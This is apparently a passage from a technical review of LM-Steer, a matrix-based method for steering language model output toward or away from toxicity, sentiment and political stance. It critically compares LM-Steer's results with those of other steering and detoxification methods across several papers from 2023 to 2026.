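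In EleutherAI's Pythia models, maximum toxicity after steering rose with model size, from 0.208 at 14 million parameters to 0.328 at 2.8 billion, while perplexity fell from 85.67 to 32.90. Han and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to control. The paper gives no figures for unsteered Pythia, so it is unclear whether steering had less effect on the larger models or they were more toxic to begin with. The result for the largest model also contradicts the paper's statement that steered models beat the baselines at every size, since DExperts, MuCoLa and the soft blacklist all score below 0.328. The paper reports the Llama-2-7B result only as a point on a chart.

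LM-Steer can reduce toxicity with very little training text, but fluency suffers. With 30 training examples, maximum toxicity was 0.322, close to the DExperts figure. The 2023 preprint adds that perplexity was high because the matrix overfitted to those few comments, while the 2024 version notes only that more data improves fluency. Both versions report a good balance between toxicity and fluency at about 3,000 examples. DExperts also works with small datasets, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to bring its toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level.

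LM-Steer generates text faster than DExperts and the other guided methods, but LoRA and DAPT add no time at all.

### Human judgements

Four students compared LM-Steer's continuations with those of GPT-2, LoRA and DExperts. For each of these three models, they looked at 50 generations and chose which continuation was less toxic, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt, or called a tie. Ties were the most common answer to every question. Frequent ties are not surprising with harmless prompts, because most single continuations are harmless too, with or without steering.

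The students judged LM-Steer less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 in 24.5% of cases and more toxic in 19.0%. The paper calls LM-Steer's toxicity advantage over the baselines significant but reports no test. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 judgements per comparison, so the split was probably 49 to 38. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 28% of the time (using a sign test, which ignores ties). The result against DExperts, 24.0% to 19.5%, is weaker. Against LoRA it is 19.0% to 11.5%, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 7% of the time. These calculations assume that all 200 judgements are independent. If several students rated the same text, they are not, and the evidence is weaker.

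The students found LM-Steer's text more relevant to the prompt than DExperts's, by 32.0% to 11.5%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. LM-Steer also beat LoRA in fluency, 21.0% to 10.0%, even though LoRA had the lower perplexity. LM-Steer was about even with GPT-2 and DExperts in fluency.

Liu and colleagues had run a larger study of this kind, with 120 prompts and three raters for each comparison. Their raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 ten percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. The corresponding margin in the LM-Steer study was 5.5 points. The comparison is rough because the raters and texts differed, but it does not support the ranking by Perspective API.

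### Sentiment

For sentiment, the training data are film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-5), which people rated from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Reviews rated 4 or 5 are the positive texts and those rated 1 or 2 are the negative ones, with about 4,000 of each.

Liu and colleagues sorted web prompts by how often unsteered GPT-2 Large gave them positive continuations. Neutral prompts led to positive continuations about half the time, negative prompts never, and positive prompts almost always. Steering against the prompt is the hardest task. The table gives the percentage of continuations that an automatic classifier labelled positive, with LM-Steer at 5ε0 or −5ε0 on GPT-2 Large.

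| Method | Steering to positive: neutral prompts | Steering to positive: negative prompts | Steering to negative: neutral prompts | Steering to negative: positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 99.1 |
| LoRA | 26.9 | 7.2 | 20.1 | 57.7 |
| Soft blacklist | 86.4 | 25.6 | 14.3 | 73.7 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 39.6 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 3.8 | 36.0 |
| LM-Steer | 90.7 | 41.2 | 8.0 | 54.8 |

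LM-Steer and DExperts perform similarly when steering towards positive text. DExperts does better on neutral prompts, while LM-Steer leads by 4.8 points on negative ones. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of LM-Steer's score across three training runs, 6.3 points, which Han and colleagues reported in 2023 but left out in 2024. In the published paper, they claim first place for positive steering based on the two smaller GPT-2 models, which reached about 57% on negative prompts, but the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium rose to 67.68.

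DExperts was clearly better at steering positive prompts toward negative sentiment. It cut the share of positive continuations to 36.0%, against 54.8% for LM-Steer, and had lower perplexity (45.91 against 57.74). LM-Steer's text was also more repetitive, whether it was steered toward positive or negative sentiment.

The soft blacklist does much worse here than in detoxification. It trails LM-Steer by 16 points on negative prompts and by 19 on positive ones, so a matrix whose effect depends on the context seems to help most when the prompt's sentiment is the opposite of the target. LoRA's results are too poor to be a fair test of it. When trained for positive sentiment, it continued neutral prompts less positively than the unsteered model did, with a perplexity of 158.56, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

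The classifier was itself trained on SST-5 reviews, so it may give higher scores to text that sounds like a film review. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar effect in models trained directly on those reviews, which turned almost every continuation towards films.

A smaller experiment combined steering with prompting. ChatGPT wrote ten instructions asking for favourable reviews with some criticism, on subjects such as *Pride and Prejudice* and the PlayStation 5, and GPT-J continued each for 25 tokens. Without steering, 94.0% of the continuations were positive. Positive steering raised this to 97.2%, and negative steering lowered it to 82.8%. LM-Steer can thus shift the tone of a prompted model, but the prompt had far more influence than the steering matrix. GPT-J was a weak model for this test because it often continued the instruction instead of writing the review.

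### Political stance

The 2023 preprint includes a case study on political stance. Han and colleagues collected 744 English tweets, hand-labelled 454 as pro-Russia and 290 as anti-Russia, and trained a matrix on the contrast between the two groups. On the annexation of Crimea, the anti-Russian setting produced a sentence about an "invasion of Ukraine's sovereign territory". The pro-Russian setting produced the phrase "geopolitical earthquake" for the same event, which is milder but hardly pro-Russian.

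They also took five pairs of news articles with opposing stances and trained a separate matrix on each article. In the printed example, the model wrote about a European diplomat seeking "action against India" when steered with a matrix trained on a Times of India article. With the matrix trained on the Reuters counterpart, it wrote about "India's crackdown on foreigners". The preprint gives excerpts but no scores and no output from the unsteered model. Because each matrix was trained on a single article, it may have learned the article's vocabulary more than its stance. The case study illustrates a possible use but is not evidence that LM-Steer controls political opinions. The published version omits it, although the statement on broader impacts still lists political stance among the experiments.

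### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Han and colleagues acknowledge that LM-Steer is less suited to syntax and logical persuasion than to wording. Their experiments could not have shown much about syntax or persuasion, because the continuations in the main tests are at most 20 tokens long, or about one sentence.

LM-Steer's other stated limit is that it needs access to the word embeddings, while DExperts needs only the model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293.

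In the 2024 paper, the authors also state that they apply the method to toxicity only to reduce it. This limit is their choice rather than a property of the matrix, since the same matrix makes the model produce insults when the steering value is negative.

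## EasyEdit2 and comparisons with other steering methods, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, Xu, Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University released EasyEdit2, an open-source toolkit that gives LM-Steer and several other steering methods a common interface. Their paper, *EasyEdit2*, compares LM-Steer with three of the others on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models much larger and newer than GPT-2. They presented the work that November in the demonstrations track of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

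### LM-Steer in the toolkit

EasyEdit2 intervenes only while the model runs, whereas the original EasyEdit permanently changes the model's weights. Its vector generator learns a steering vector from examples (for LM-Steer, a matrix), and its vector applier attaches the result to the model. A library provides ready-made vectors and tools for merging them. The evaluators score the output using fixed rules, classifiers or another language model.

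The toolkit's documentation is *An Easy-to-use Steering Framework for Editing Large Language Models*, from zjunlp, the Zhejiang group's GitHub account. A user chooses a steering method in one settings file and specifies the model, training data and output folder in another. One script then trains the vector or matrix and saves it, and a second script loads it and generates text. The worked examples use contrastive activation addition (CAA), a simpler method, so LM-Steer users must adapt them. vLLM, a library for fast text generation, can speed up both training and application for CAA, but only training for LM-Steer.

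The documentation does not make clear whether the merging tools accept steer matrices. The tools offer a plain weighted sum and two variants, TIES and DARE-TIES, which discard some entries first to reduce conflicts. The library's only merged vector combines safety and sentiment and comes from CAA. A user could add two steer matrices by hand.

zjunlp's *The EasyEdit2 Project*, the toolkit's website, advertises control without additional training. This is not true of LM-Steer, whose matrix has to be trained for each model and each attribute.

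EasyEdit2 includes part of LM-Steer's code. Its paper describes the method as a transformation of output embeddings but lists it under "activation-based interventions". That label is defensible because the code by Han and colleagues edits the context vector, which is an activation, and leaves the embedding table unchanged. In *AI Steerability 360*, a similar toolkit from IBM, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) distinguish "state" controls, which change hidden states during a run, from "output" controls, which change how the model picks its words, for instance by adjusting logits. LM-Steer could be classified as either, because its code edits a hidden state and the effect is to adjust the logits.

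### The methods in the comparison

CAA starts from pairs of examples, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing its opposite. It runs both through the model, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and averages the differences to get a single vector v. During generation, CAA adds mv to each hidden state at that layer, where the user sets the multiplier m. In an example from Miehling and colleagues, subtracting a sycophancy vector at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat stopped the model from endorsing an opinion just because the user held it.

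Steering Target Atoms (STA) refines the CAA vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, so STA can concentrate the vector on those relevant to the target. STA needs an autoencoder for the model being steered, and Xu and colleagues could not apply it to Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because none was available.

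With automatic prompts, the user names a concept and the model writes an instruction to go with the input. This method needs no examples or access to the model's internals, but it has no multiplier to adjust.

| Method | Where it acts | What it learns | Data needed | How the effect depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Hidden states at one layer | One vector | Contrasting pairs | Same vector everywhere, but later layers process it together with the text |
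| STA | Hidden states at one layer | A refined CAA vector | Contrasting pairs and a sparse autoencoder | As for CAA |
| Automatic prompts | Input text | Nothing | A named concept | Through the whole network |
| LM-Steer | Context vector, after the last layer | A square matrix | Labelled texts, ideally of both kinds | Through the term cᵀWe |

Xu and colleagues add the CAA vector at layer 24 of Gemma and layer 16 of Qwen. The many layers that follow can make the vector's effect vary with the text, whereas in LM-Steer all such variation has to come from the matrix.

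### Results on Gemma and Qwen

For safety, Xu and colleagues trained on 2,000 comments from the same Jigsaw competition that Han and colleagues used, and tested on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The safety score is the percentage of outputs that Perspective API rates below 0.5 for toxicity. About 42% of the unsteered models' outputs were rated 0.5 or higher, so the prompts were probably much more provocative than the harmless openings in the 2024 tests.

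The sentiment experiments used 2,000 film review excerpts for training and the neutral prompts from the LM-Steer experiments for testing. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled positive, with fluency in brackets.

| Test | No steering | CAA | STA | LM-Steer | Automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: safety | 58.29 (4.619) | 64.72 (4.662) | 63.55 (4.672) | 63.80 (4.422) | 58.96 (4.481) |
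| Gemma: sentiment | 59.38 (4.901) | 72.76 (4.949) | 72.78 (4.954) | 60.38 (4.147) | 66.96 (4.021) |
| Qwen: safety | 58.38 (4.708) | 66.88 (4.371) | – | 73.47 (4.425) | 60.13 (4.676) |
| Qwen: sentiment | 55.54 (5.029) | 66.32 (5.050) | – | 59.38 (3.320) | 62.16 (4.140) |

Fluency here is n-gram entropy, which measures how varied a text's short word sequences are. If it is measured in bits, as is usual, a drop from 5.029 to 3.320 is like going from about 33 equally common sequences to 10. Repetition would cause such a drop, but so would shorter outputs.

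LM-Steer's safety score on Qwen is the best in the table for that task, 6.6 points above CAA's score on the same model. On Gemma, it trails CAA by 0.9 points. If each prompt received one continuation, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the sampling of outputs could explain the gap on Gemma but not the one on Qwen. But the table has no error bars and doesn't show how much a score varies when the same method is trained again. In Han and colleagues' sentiment tests on GPT-2, the standard deviation between training runs reached 6.3 points on the hardest prompts.

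LM-Steer raises the sentiment score by only 1.0 point on Gemma and 3.8 on Qwen, while CAA raises it by 13.4 and 10.8. LM-Steer's small gains are surprising because it had raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to about 91% on GPT-2 Large. Too small a steering value is unlikely to be the reason, since the large drop in fluency shows that the matrix changed the text considerably.

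Xu and colleagues attribute LM-Steer's uneven results to its need for extra training, its sensitivity to hyperparameters and its reliance on labelled data. The extra training is a drawback, but it doesn't explain a low score. The reliance on labelled data doesn't explain it well either, because CAA also needs positive and negative examples, and LM-Steer doesn't require them in matched pairs. Sensitivity to hyperparameters is more plausible, though the paper has no experiment that varies them. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because a steer matrix for models of this size has more than ten million entries, and 2,000 short texts may be too few to train it.

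Xu and colleagues write that prompting often performs well with little set-up, citing AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models towards many different concepts. But in their own test, automatic prompts barely improved safety. They seem to have used the base versions of both models, which haven't been specially trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about prompting a chatbot.

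### Independent tests of LM-Steer

The evidence for sensitivity to settings comes from *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, ICLR 2025), which ran LM-Steer on four models as a baseline for its own detoxification method. That method trains a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generates text to which the original model assigns much higher probability than the toxic copy does. Fine-tuning another model on 640 such texts makes it less toxic, even if its architecture and tokenizer are different.

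The test used 940 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset whose statements about social groups are often hostile without containing insults. The researchers measured toxicity probability over 25 short continuations per prompt, as in the earlier tests, but scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows averages over five runs, for prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, with UniDetox at the stronger of its two settings.

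| Model | Toxicity probability: no steering | LM-Steer | UniDetox | MMLU: no steering | LM-Steer | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 34.36 | 30.83 | 30.18 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 39.32 | 34.75 | 33.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 41.74 | 40.82 | 36.25 |

LM-Steer reduced toxicity on all three models, but only slightly on OPT. DExperts did better than LM-Steer on Falcon (0.30) and Llama-2 (0.45), while on GPT-2 XL only UniDetox did. LM-Steer also lowered MMLU scores by 3.5 points on OPT and 4.6 points on Falcon, a large part of what these models score above guessing. The 2024 tests did not measure this side effect. UniDetox lowered MMLU scores at least as much on each of the three models, and its text was also less varied.

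Lu and colleagues tuned the steering value separately for each model, choosing 0.2ε0 for OPT and 1.1ε0 for Falcon and Llama-2. At 1.1ε0, perplexity rose from 8.56 to about 10 on Llama-2, but from 17.30 to 52.35 on OPT. A steering value that does little harm to one model's text can therefore badly degrade another's, even when the models are of similar size.

The results also depend on how much the tuning allowed perplexity to rise. Lu and colleagues tuned for the lowest toxicity with perplexity no more than 10% above UniDetox's highest for the same model. That highest value was 31.61 on Falcon but only 9.04 on Llama-2, so LM-Steer had a much higher limit on Falcon. LM-Steer's perplexity on Falcon was 29.05, nearly three times that of the unsteered model. Its large reduction in toxicity there is therefore not evidence that the method suits Falcon better.

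LM-Steer was also handicapped in this test because Lu and colleagues trained its matrix only on toxic text and then steered away from it. Without non-toxic text for contrast, steering also suppresses whatever else is typical of the hate speech dataset.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi et al., 2025) compared LM-Steer with steering based on sparse autoencoders. The tests ran GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used Detoxify to score one continuation per prompt. Switching off the autoencoder's toxicity features lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. LM-Steer lowered it more than this on Gemma but not on GPT-2.

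Subtracting a toxicity feature's vector at every token worked better than LM-Steer on both models when the steering was strong enough. Steering that strongly made nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent, while Gemma remained about as fluent as before. The comparison favours the autoencoder methods, because Goyal and colleagues tried five strengths and reported the best features, but ran LM-Steer only with its default settings. The OPT result shows how badly a fixed steering value can work on a new model.

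Goyal and colleagues also compared Detoxify with Perspective API on one set of outputs and found a correlation of 0.91, so Detoxify is a reasonable candidate for rescoring older methods once Perspective API closes.

Later papers add less than one would expect from their tables. Two papers from 2026 include LM-Steer as a baseline. *Detoxification for LLM* again uses a matrix trained on toxic data. *From Black Box to Controller*, which introduces NeuroSteer, lists toxicity and perplexity figures for LM-Steer that match those from 2024 to the last digit, so they were evidently copied rather than replicated.

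Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended LM-Steer in *From Word to World*. Their method, CultureSteer, learns one matrix per culture and applies it to the hidden state, so that Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B predicts the words that people in a culture such as Britain's or China's associate with a cue like "red". The score is the share of human associations that appear among the model's top 20 words, with common associations weighted more heavily. CultureSteer raised Llama's average score across four cultural groups from 34.0 to 58.6, while the better of two prompting methods reached 46.5. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA on human word associations, so the gain cannot be attributed to the matrices alone.

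No published work appears to test LM-Steer on a current frontier model. The largest model in these comparisons is Gemma-2-9B, released in 2024.

### Edits to the input embeddings and to middle layers

Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025) introduced TinyTE in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*. TinyTE shifts the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model, instead of the output embeddings that LM-Steer transforms. The paper reports competitive performance while training about 0.0001% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 7,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in a steer matrix for Llama-2-7B.

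The same trick would do nothing to the output embeddings. Adding a fixed vector b to each of them gives

cᵀ(e + b) = cᵀe + cᵀb

and the last term is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. A shift at the input passes through every layer and can affect different texts differently. At the output, a change to the embeddings has to treat tokens differently to have any effect, which is what the matrix in LM-Steer does.

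Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper at ACL 2026 by an overlapping team, place weight edits and activation edits in a single formula. A layer with weights M and bias b turns its input h into Mh + b, and steering changes this to

(M + m₁ΔM)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. LoRA and other weight edits change M, while adding a steering vector changes b. LM-Steer also fits this formula, although the main experiments edit middle layers. If E is the table of output embeddings, with one row per token, the unsteered logits are Ec and the steered ones are (E + εEWᵀ)c. LM-Steer is thus a weight edit to the output layer, with ΔM = EWᵀ, and a soft blacklist is a bias edit to the same layer.

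The paper also separates steering's effect on preference from its effect on utility. For each prompt, it takes a matched pair of answers, one positive and one negative. Preference is the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Utility, which is meant to capture whether the model still gives a coherent and relevant answer, is the log-odds of the sum of the two probabilities.

Suppose the positive answer has a probability of 3% and the negative one 1%. Preference is log 3, or 1.10, and utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, 4%, or −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −4.60. One weakness of the utility measure is that it counts probability moved to a third, equally good answer as a loss.

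In tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors produced similar curves for preference and utility. Preference at first rose in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering strength and declined as steering became stronger in either direction. Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes hidden states out of the region that the remaining layers can process reliably.

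LM-Steer should behave differently in one respect. For two candidate next words p and n in a given context, it changes the log of their probability ratio by

ε cᵀW(e_p − e_n)

LM-Steer changes the log-odds between two words in exact proportion to the steering strength ε, so the preference between them never levels off. The proposed explanation for lost utility can't apply directly either, because only a dot product and a softmax follow the edit. The text probably deteriorates because, as ε grows, the steering term outweighs the original score cᵀe, and word choice depends less on what fits the preceding text.

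Measuring preference and utility separately would help explain LM-Steer's poor sentiment results on Qwen. A classifier applied only to the finished text can't distinguish a matrix that never learned positive sentiment from one that learned it but degraded the sentences. The probabilities of matched positive and negative answers could distinguish them, but none of the comparisons above includes this measurement for LM-Steer.
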